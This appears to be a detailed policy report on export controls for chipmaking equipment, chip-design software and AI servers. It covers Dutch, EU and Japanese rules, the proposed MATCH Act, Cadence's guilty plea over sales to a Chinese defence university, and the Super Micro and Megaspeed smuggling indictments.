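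The April 2025 changes, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), mostly cover items used with lithography scanners rather than the scanners themselves. One entry covers equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by 1 percent or more. Another covers computational lithography, software that adjusts the pattern on a mask to compensate for distortions in printing. Both would help a foundry get more out of machines it already has.

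### How the EU divides the work

EU Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, splits export control between the EU, which is responsible for trade policy, and its member states, which are responsible for national security. All 27 countries apply a common control list, Annex I, which the European Commission can amend under Articles 17 and 18 unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. National authorities decide on licences, so the EU can require a licence for an ASML machine, but the Dutch government grants or refuses it.

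Article 9 allows a country to control further items on grounds of public security or human rights, and it is the legal basis for the Dutch chip orders. National lists are weaker inside a single market because moving a machine from the Netherlands to Germany is not an export. The Dutch order doesn't apply to that move, and a later shipment from Germany to China falls under German rules. Article 10 allows member states to enforce each other's lists but doesn't require them to.

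For years the EU's common control list mostly followed the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands listed items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar in a national regulation, the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatscourant, 2024). In September 2025 the Commission moved most of these items to the common list, effective 15 November.

The Netherlands then repealed its general national list and shortened the one for chipmaking machines, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out. Scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less are now on the EU's list. Those between 1.50 and 2.40, which include the 1980i, are still only on the Dutch list. The EU therefore has a common control on the newer immersion machines but not the older ones, though this makes little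 practical difference while ASML ships the older ones from the Netherlands.

The EU has done less about chips and computers. Its list covers computers above 70 weighted teraflops. That measure counts only calculations at 64-bit precision or higher, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The list also covers radiation-hardened chips, encryption products, and software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type succeeding those in current phones. The 2025 update added quantum computers and chips that work near absolute zero, and the September 2026 update added some advanced computing chips. But the regulation has no counterpart to the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, and it doesn't single out China.

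### Japan

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences. On 23 July 2023 METI added 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to the controls. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The mix fits Japanese industry, whose largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, specialises in coating, deposition, etching and cleaning.

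The Japanese rules define equipment by the technology it uses or its performance, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains, and they don't mention China. In principle they apply to every destination, but exporters get a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. China is not among them, so exporters need an individual licence to ship there. The Dutch order is also formally "country-neutral", in the words of the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). This wording lets both governments say they are protecting security in general and leaves them free to approve sales to China.

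METI added quantum computers, some electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology to its controls in 2024, and about a dozen more chip-related items in May 2025. It also keeps an end-user list of foreign organisations that it suspects of links to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence to supply even ordinary goods to a listed organisation, unless the use is clearly harmless. METI added dozens more Chinese organisations to the list in January 2025. The grounds for listing are narrower than those for the American Entity List, which can cover a company for any national security or foreign policy reason.

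China objected to the 2023 rules, and that August it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. A report carried by Nordot described this as apparent retaliation against the American controls, so Japan may have suffered for decisions made mostly in Washington. The harshest measure aimed at Japan itself came in January 2026, when China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users because of a remark by Japan's prime minister about defending Taiwan, not because of lithography. The same week, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking gas. Any dispute with Beijing could therefore spread to materials that Japan's chip industry needs.

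### Where the three regimes differ

The three countries now restrict similar machines. They differ more in how they treat plants that already have machines:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing at advanced Chinese plants | Licence required | Allowed | Allowed |
| Spare parts | Licence for any American part at such plants | Licence for parts specially designed for listed machines | No blanket control on parts for such plants |
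| Citizens working abroad | US-person rule | No general equivalent | No general equivalent |
| A restricted buyer's subsidiaries | Named ones only, while the 50 percent rule is suspended | Case by case | Case by case, or by name on the end-user list |

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the difference in servicing "a major gap". A scanner needs constant adjustment and regular replacement of worn parts, and its maker's engineers are by far the best people to do this. KLA, Lam and Applied Materials need a licence to send engineers to an advanced Chinese plant, but ASML and Tokyo Electron do not. Because the rule also covers ASML's American employees, the company told them in October 2022 to stop serving Chinese customers, while their Dutch colleagues could carry on.

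The Dutch orders affect maintenance indirectly, because they cover specially designed parts and the technology needed to use a listed machine. But they don't restrict repair work itself, and many of the older machines in Chinese plants aren't listed in any order.

American toolmakers also build machines through subsidiaries in Malaysia and South Korea. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made machines, which brought machines from such factories under US export controls regardless of who owned the factories. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so a Tokyo Electron machine from Japan is outside this extension, while the same machine from a non-exempt country could fall under it.

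ASML also sends some items from the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML had applied in 2023 and 2024 for American licences covering its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. ASML could still supply the same customers from the Netherlands.

### Stockpiles, unlisted plants and loose parts

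The three governments reached their understanding in January 2023, but ASML's newest immersion machines did not stop going to China until about a year later. Chinese buyers had plenty of warning. The committee gives China's share of ASML's immersion sales by number of machines, and ASML's published totals show roughly how many that was:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines sold worldwide | 81 | 125 | 129 |
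| China's share | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Machines for China (approximate) | 21 | 56 | 90 |

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill only when other customers delayed theirs, and China was building many plants for ordinary chips. But the choice of models suggests that the controls influenced the purchases. Orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, and orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. For most of that time, the 1980i was restricted only at certain advanced plants.

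The 1980i can print 7-nanometre chips, so it matters a lot which plant a machine goes to and whether it stays there. Buyers said their machines were for older kinds of chip. Moving one to an advanced line in breach of its licence would be evasion. Buying one for an unlisted plant was legal, as were most of the transactions the committee describes. The committee says it isn't accusing any toolmaker of breaking the law.

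Sales also moved from listed plants to unlisted ones. Lam Research got 29 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 from companies that were already under US restrictions, but only 7 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies that were restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 percent to 59 percent. The difference between the two shares, which is the revenue from companies that Washington restricted only later, rose from about 10 percent to about 52 percent. The committee suspects that the new customers were buying in place of the old ones. The figures are consistent with that, but several of the buyers were building their first plants, which could also explain their purchases.

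Common ownership makes this easier. The committee points to CXMT, a memory maker under US restrictions, and CXJD, an unrestricted company with the same ultimate owner. All five toolmakers sold to CXJD. The 50 percent rule would not necessarily have covered CXJD, because it is a sister company of CXMT, not a subsidiary.

BIS itself left a large gap in its controls on SMIC. When it listed the company in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or finer. Few machines other than EUV scanners met that test, because most tools can make several generations of chip. By the end of 2024, two toolmakers had filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS had approved 149, denied 27 and either returned the rest without a decision or not yet ruled on them. The approved items may well have been for older production lines.

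Components get less attention than complete machines, and most are uncontrolled. A Chinese toolmaker that wants to build its own scanner needs precision stages, valves, lasers and optics, many of which have other industrial uses. The committee recommends restricting the most important components. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce for parts with thousands of ordinary buyers, but easier for something like a Zeiss lens.

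Allied companies gained the most from all this. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million worth of equipment to companies that were on a US restricted list at the time, less than half as much as in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. (Some of these lists restrict investment and not exports, so a sale to a listed company did not necessarily need a licence even for an American firm.)

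China as a whole accounted for 36 percent of ASML's revenue that year, or about €10 billion, and 59 percent of the lithography machines it sold. Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies made up 21.3 percent of its Chinese revenue, which implies that it earned about $5.8 billion in China in its 2024 financial year. By December 2026 the Chinese share of ASML's revenue had fallen to about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

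### China's own lithography machines

In 2015 a Chinese state roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. According to the committee, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable immersion machine by October 2025.

Chinese lithography machines still lagged well behind ASML's in 2024. One that China's industry ministry promoted that September could print features of 65 nanometres with an overlay error of 8 nanometres, five times that of ASML's 1980i. In 2025 SMIC was testing a newer prototype from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. SiCarrier works closely with Huawei and recently raised $2.8 billion for one of its subsidiaries.

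China is also working on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about two decades to get from its first prototypes to commercial production, although a follower who knows that a design works can avoid many failed approaches.

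China has done much better with other machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. The committee argues that stricter controls would not speed this up, because Beijing already spends as much as its toolmakers can absorb. That is plausible for state funding, but stricter controls could also bring the toolmakers more customers. A Chinese foundry that can buy from Tokyo Electron has little reason to buy an inferior local machine, just as Chinese internet companies had little use for domestic AI chips before the controls.

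### The MATCH Act

Washington's current answer to the gaps is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. A companion bill in the Senate has the support of both Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Jim Risch, a senior Republican. As introduced, it would do three main things:

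1. Ban sales of "chokepoint" machines to anywhere in China, including at least immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etching machines, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.
2. Close the servicing gap at specified Chinese plants.
3. Give allies 150 days to show progress towards matching controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose them unilaterally through the foreign direct product rule, as the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* explains.

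The House Select Committee on the CCP believes BIS could already take the third option, which would mean withdrawing the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands. The bill would require BIS to do so by a deadline.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors dropped some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept the countrywide one on ASML's immersion machines. In July the bill seemed set to pass as part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report published by the Office of Senator Banks.

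The Dutch government wants to stop the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also voiced serious concerns, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Their main objection is that the bill would take away Dutch discretion over licences for the most important machines. The Netherlands accepted American limits in 2023 and 2024 but kept control of licensing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill also puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. ASML's total revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion. If China accounts for a fifth of that, its share is about $7.5 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that ASML would lose nearly all its business there.

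Supporters of the bill answer that the chips would still be made somewhere. Peter Wennink made a similar argument when he was ASML's chief executive, saying that if China were excluded, customers would build the plants elsewhere after "a temporary hiccup". That is a good reason to think ASML would survive, but it doesn't settle whether the bill would achieve its purpose.

The servicing clause would probably have the fastest effect. A ban on sales stops Chinese foundries from adding scanners, but they can keep using the around 170 immersion machines they bought in three years. Without ASML's engineers and parts, those machines would lose accuracy and output, perhaps within months, and multipatterning tolerates very little loss of either. But Chinese engineers would then have to learn to maintain the machines themselves, which would help them build their own, and ASML would lose track of where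 its machines are. The bill's value therefore depends heavily on how soon China can make a good immersion machine. If that is still five or more years away, a cut-off could hold back China's production of AI chips through a period that many in Washington consider decisive. If Yuliangsheng's prototype is close to working in volume, the bill would mostly bring the company customers.

On 8 December IO+ reported that Congress might not act until 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the bill too broad and wanted to amend it first, and there might not be time for that before Congress passed the defence bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington for two days of talks, which ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) called a last-ditch attempt to stop the proposed ban.

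## Chip design software: the 2025 suspension and the Cadence case

Even a Chinese foundry with all the machines it needs can't make chips without designs. A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of it American. Unlike a lithography machine, a program can stop working when its maker withholds a licence key, but it is also far easier to copy.

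### From description to layout

Engineers first use a language such as Verilog to describe what the chip should do. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, sets out how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the chip's clock. They then run the code in simulation software to find errors. Simulating a whole processor on ordinary computers is extremely slow, so large teams also use emulators, which are cabinets of special hardware that imitate the chip before it is made.

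Synthesis software then turns the RTL code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement and routing software gives each gate a position and draws the wires. More programs check the result before manufacture. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) describes two such checks. One program works out the resistance and capacitance of the wires, which engineers need to calculate how signals travel, and another tests whether power reaches every part of the chip reliably. A last check compares the layout with the foundry's rules. The finished file, usually in GDSII format, contains the shapes that go onto the masks.

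### Why three companies dominate

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA cover nearly all of these steps and hold roughly three-quarters of the world market. They have spent decades buying smaller rivals, and they spend heavily on research. Synopsys spent about $2 billion on research in its 2024 financial year, a third of its revenue. Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, had revenue of about $170 million that year. Customers are also cautious, because a mistake that gets past the checks can cost tens of millions of dollars in new masks and cause months of delay.

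The foundries' data files are probably the hardest advantage to copy. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which contains electrical models of its transistors, libraries of ready-made gates and thousands of rules on widths and spacings. Much of this comes in formats for particular programs, and the layout rules usually come as a file for Siemens's Calibre. The three companies start working with TSMC and Samsung years before a new process enters production, and the foundries certify each program for it. A newcomer needs the same confidential data and a foundry willing to do the testing. Chinese suppliers can work with SMIC, but its processes are well behind TSMC's, so no foundry in China can test their tools for the newest chips.

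### The narrow controls of 2022 and 2024

In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) began to control software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed on the control. In these transistors the gate, the electrode that switches the current, surrounds the current's path on every side, rather than on three sides as in the previous type, the FinFET. The Commerce Department considered the new type key to chips of 3 nanometres and below, according to Converge Digest.

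The new entry, 3D006, covers only programs specially designed to turn RTL code into a layout for such chips, or to optimise their power use or timing. Most design programs handle several types of transistor, and BIS asked companies to comment on which features were specific to the new type. The entry does not cover tools for FinFETs. In May 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process with FinFETs. A Chinese company could therefore design one of the world's most advanced phone chips without needing software covered by the 2022 control.

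BIS went further in December 2024, in the same rule that restricted high-bandwidth memory. Since then, exporters have needed an export licence for design software if they know the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. The rule also confirmed that BIS treats a licence key like the program it unlocks, so renewing a customer's key can require an export licence too. Xiaomi could still buy the software because its chip was made in Taiwan.

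### Six weeks in 2025

On 23 May 2025, the day after Xiaomi's launch, BIS began notifying the three companies by letter that they needed licences for China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. BIS had used such letters against Nvidia because they take effect at once and need no published rule. The letter to Cadence covered software and technology under the codes 3D991 and 3E991, which include ordinary design tools for both old and new chips. Cadence needed a licence if any party to a deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere.

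Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal memo that Reuters obtained. The restriction described in the memo also covered foreign companies' employees at Chinese sites. Chinese customers lost access to support websites. Programs with a valid license key apparently kept working, but their users could expect no updates, help or new keys.

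Cadence's shares fell about 11 percent and Synopsys's about 10 percent on 28 May, when the *Financial Times* reported the letters. China had provided $573 million of Cadence's $4.64 billion revenue in 2024, according to the research firm Kharon, and about 16 percent of Synopsys's. Synopsys withdrew its sales forecast.

The letters were part of a quarrel over rare earths. Washington thought China was approving exports of these metals too slowly after a tariff truce in mid-May, and besides sending the letters it restricted shipments of ethane and jet-engine parts. Negotiators met in London in June and agreed that China would speed up its approvals and the United States would lift its new restrictions. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. China had some leverage over Synopsys in particular, whose $35 billion purchase of the software company Ansys still needed approval from China's competition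 regulator. The regulator approved it on 14 July.

The suspension did little visible damage to Cadence, whose revenue for April to June was about 20 percent higher than a year earlier. Synopsys reported in September that quarterly sales of its ready-made circuit designs had fallen 8 percent, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. It blamed both the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new projects in China, and trouble at a large foundry customer, so it is unclear how much of the fall in sales was due to BIS. The episode also reveals little about how a lasting cut-off would affect Chinese designers. An advanced chip takes a year or more to design, so six weeks without support is a minor disruption, and the suspension probably did more to warn Chinese companies than to delay their chips.

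In October 2025 President Trump responded to China's new rare-earth controls by threatening a further 100 percent tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, a much wider restriction than the one on chip design software. The administration did not define the term, which could have covered anything from design tools to office programs. Reuters reported that officials were also considering restrictions on goods containing or made with American software. Trump and Xi met in Busan two days before the deadline, and the threat lapsed. None of the four changes that BIS announced in its November 2026 rule concerns design software.

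### Cadence and the university in Changsha

On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2 and which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015. The software and circuit designs included items under the two codes named in the letter to Cadence, while the hardware had a separate code, 3B991. At the time, an ordinary Chinese company could buy such items without a licence, so the sales were illegal only because of who the buyer was.

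Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold to the university since 2002 under the name Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions between 2015 and 2020:

| | Transactions | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware sold | 10 | 22.0 |
| Hardware lent, with related software | 22 | 9.9 |
| Ready-made circuit designs | 7 | 10.8 |
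| Software sold | 17 | 2.6 |
| Total | 56 | 45.3 |

The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* counts 59 exports, but the plea agreement also gives 56. Hardware, including emulators, made up about 70 percent of the exports' value and was the hardest part to hide, because technicians had to install and repair it. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another noted that it had no internet access. Cadence's records listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.

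Some Cadence employees clearly knew that CSCC was connected to the university. Cadence's export control officer announced the university's listing by email on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025), employees later emailed licence keys for CSCC's contract to university addresses. They also concealed the connection from the compliance staff, which until 2019 consisted of one officer for the entire company.

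Managers outside China had warning signs too. A vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote in 2016 that CSCC designed chips for the Tianhe supercomputer, and he approved two later deals. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English". Cadence then shipped another $15.6 million of goods. A 2019 sales plan promised CSCC strong support on a 7-nanometre project, so at least some of this help went to an advanced chip.

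The company's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, after a change in the rules on military users led them to check customers more thoroughly. They stopped sales to CSCC, but Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that supplied the Tianhe machines and that one employee called "the same customer". Phytium received software and circuit designs until February 2021, two months before BIS listed it as well. BIS added the name CSCC to the university's entry only in June 2022. For more than seven years, a search of the Entity List for "CSCC" would have found nothing, although anyone who visited CSCC could see its connection to the university.

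Cadence agreed to a fine of $72.5 million, 20 percent below the legal maximum, and also had to forfeit the $45.3 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid to the other, which reduced the total to about $140.6 million. That is three times the value of the goods but only 3 percent of Cadence's 2024 revenue. The agreement, which needed a judge's approval, also provides for three years of probation, and BIS ordered two audits of the company's export compliance.

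### Licence keys and copies

The BIS order also describes a smaller failure at Cadence. Gaps in the company's systems meant that Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could still download its programs after BIS had listed the three firms. But they got no keys for most of those programs, so they could not lawfully unlock them.

A license key usually works only on specified computers and until a fixed date. A tool company can refuse to renew it or withhold the updates that a new manufacturing process requires. Governments have less control over chipmaking machines already delivered, which keep working as long as someone can maintain them.

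However, users can get round a missing key by altering the program, and one altered copy can serve any number of engineers. Public evidence of how common this is in China comes mostly from the companies' lawsuits. In 2021 Cadence sued Syntronic, a Swedish engineering company, over circuit-board design software that it said Syntronic's Beijing subsidiary was using without licences. Cadence relied on data that the software had sent back over the internet. It would not receive such data from offline computers like those at the university's site.

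A copied program still works for the chip generations it supported when it was copied. It soon becomes outdated for customers of TSMC, which introduces a new process every two or three years, but it stays useful much longer for customers of SMIC, because controls on chipmaking machines have slowed SMIC down. A 2019 version already supported TSMC's 7-nanometre process, though SMIC would have to supply compatible data files for its own. Cutting off software therefore does least harm to the Chinese chips that worry Washington most, such as Huawei's, and more to companies like Xiaomi that design for foundries abroad.

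### Chinese and open-source tools

Chinese suppliers are the main lawful alternative. Huawei said in early 2023 that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and larger. Later that year it was selling a 7-nanometre phone chip, so it had tools for that generation too, but it is not publicly known how much of the work was done with Chinese software.

Empyrean, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024, is strongest in tools for analogue chips and display panels. Its recent deals aim to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, according to Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026). These gaps include some of the central steps in designing a processor. One of the deals is for a controlling stake in a logic optimisation specialist, according to Li's *China's Empyrean Tech targets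 digital EDA gaps* (2026).

The tools for each step must also work together, and Chinese companies have made some progress on this. In November 2026 Huawei presented a chain of Chinese tools that it had tested on a real chip project with designers, foundries and packaging companies. The head of Phlexing, one of the suppliers, called it the industry's first successful integration of its kind. He has an interest in saying so, and TechNode does not specify the chip generation. Huawei also wants to stack circuits vertically to make up for its lack of advanced lithography, which requires new design tools. Empyrean and researchers at Peking University have announced some, but analysts cited in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) still expect progress to be difficult.

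Open-source tools are an uncontrolled channel, because the American rules generally do not cover published software. OpenROAD, which researchers led by the University of California San Diego began in 2018 with money from the Pentagon's research agency, turns RTL code into a finished chip layout. China's iEDA, from Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and partner institutes, performs many of the same steps. Both still need a foundry's data files, which are rarely public for advanced processes.

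| Route | Most advanced generation with public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed American tools | Whatever the copied version supports, possibly 5 nm or finer | No updates or support |
| Chinese commercial tools | 14 nm for a broad set of tools, by Huawei's account; some individual tools go further | Gaps in digital design |
| OpenROAD | 12 nm | Weaker results than commercial tools on large chips |
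| iEDA | 28 nm | Few finished chips so far |

None of the legal routes yet has a public record of taking a large AI chip from start to finish at 7 nanometres.

AI could make access to the American tools easier to cut off. *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the chip-design model Synopsys announced with OpenAI in September 2026 runs on computers OpenAI hosts. Customers therefore have no copy to keep. Cadence, by contrast, lets customers run its models wherever they choose. But Synopsys is also looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it build similar tools for the Chinese market, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by IT Home. It would be much harder for Washington to cut off access to a Chinese partner's model.

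## Smuggled servers: the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

The university in Changsha bought Cadence's tools under another name. Prosecutors allege that Chinese buyers of AI servers have done something similar on a much larger scale, with companies in third countries posing as the customer. The largest American case of this kind concerns Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Since December 2026 the case has also involved Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore.

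### The charges of March 2026

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, an American citizen, was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company that made the servers. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

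The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in South-East Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in South-East Asia.
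3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives gave the manufacturer false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the indictment lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the restricted chips. If the servers were always meant for China, they needed a licence from the start, despite the stops on the way.

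According to the March announcement, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of goods from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and news reports usually give that total as the size of the scheme. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, but that figure covers only about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. Assuming a server with eight chips costs $400,000, $510 million would buy about 1,300 servers, or 10,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips.

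Accounts of the indictment also differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld gives 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) gives October 2023. That month, BIS announced the rule that ended lawful sales of the A800 and H800 to China, so the earlier date would suggest that the smuggling began just as the legal supply was about to end.

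In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, to check where its servers were. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. They allegedly reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

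An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed the replicas, but doing so takes power, cooling and some technical skill, which an inspector at a storage warehouse may well lack.

### The superseding indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns and runs an electronics company in China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the alleged diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Prosecutors allege Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and placed orders through his own companies to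 hide who wanted them.

The manufacturer had stopped dealing with Megaspeed by then, having put a compliance hold on the company in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarises the indictment and Associated Press reporting. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked him to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025 Liaw urged Shao to order another 256. At the usual eight chips per server, those 256 would contain 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, and the chips would have been much better than DeepSeek's H800s.

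Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different companies. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, yet prosecutors say Super Micro was still auditing Company-1's purchases that August. If they are different companies, the alleged conspirators had at least two channels, and blocking Megaspeed left the one through Company-1 open.

AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the servers' alleged recipients also included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. These allegations concern who the customers were and do not establish whether the armed forces used the chips. "Ties" is also a loose word, since large Chinese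 technology companies often sell to both the army and civilians.

### What the court has established

| | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts in October |
| Liaw | Arranged orders from inside the manufacturer | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Chang | Arranged orders from Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Shao | Financed and coordinated shipments | Fugitive |
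| Super Micro | Made the servers | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | One of the hidden buyers | Not charged |

Sun, who pleaded guilty, is the only defendant convicted so far. He admitted to obstruction and to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew or did, and the remaining claims are still accusations. Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

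Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. That would mean prosecutors were still collecting evidence from the company well after they had charged its co-founder.

Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The indictment partly supports this, because it describes false records meant to deceive the compliance staff. But one of the three was a co-founder who sat on the board. A compliance department would struggle to resist pressure from someone that senior, or to check a customer properly if he is helping the customer lie.

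### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement in November 2026, the month before the indictment, that they had been investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations since 2024. Officials sought records from Nvidia in May 2025, and an on-site check followed in June. That month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of companies to which it would not sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The inquiry then reportedly paused.

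The *New York Times* made the suspicions public in October 2025, in an article about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips through Megaspeed. In November 2026 BIS put seven firms on the Entity List as a result of the inquiry. BIS based the listing on a risk of diversion, not on a finding that any diversion took place. To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests, while a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

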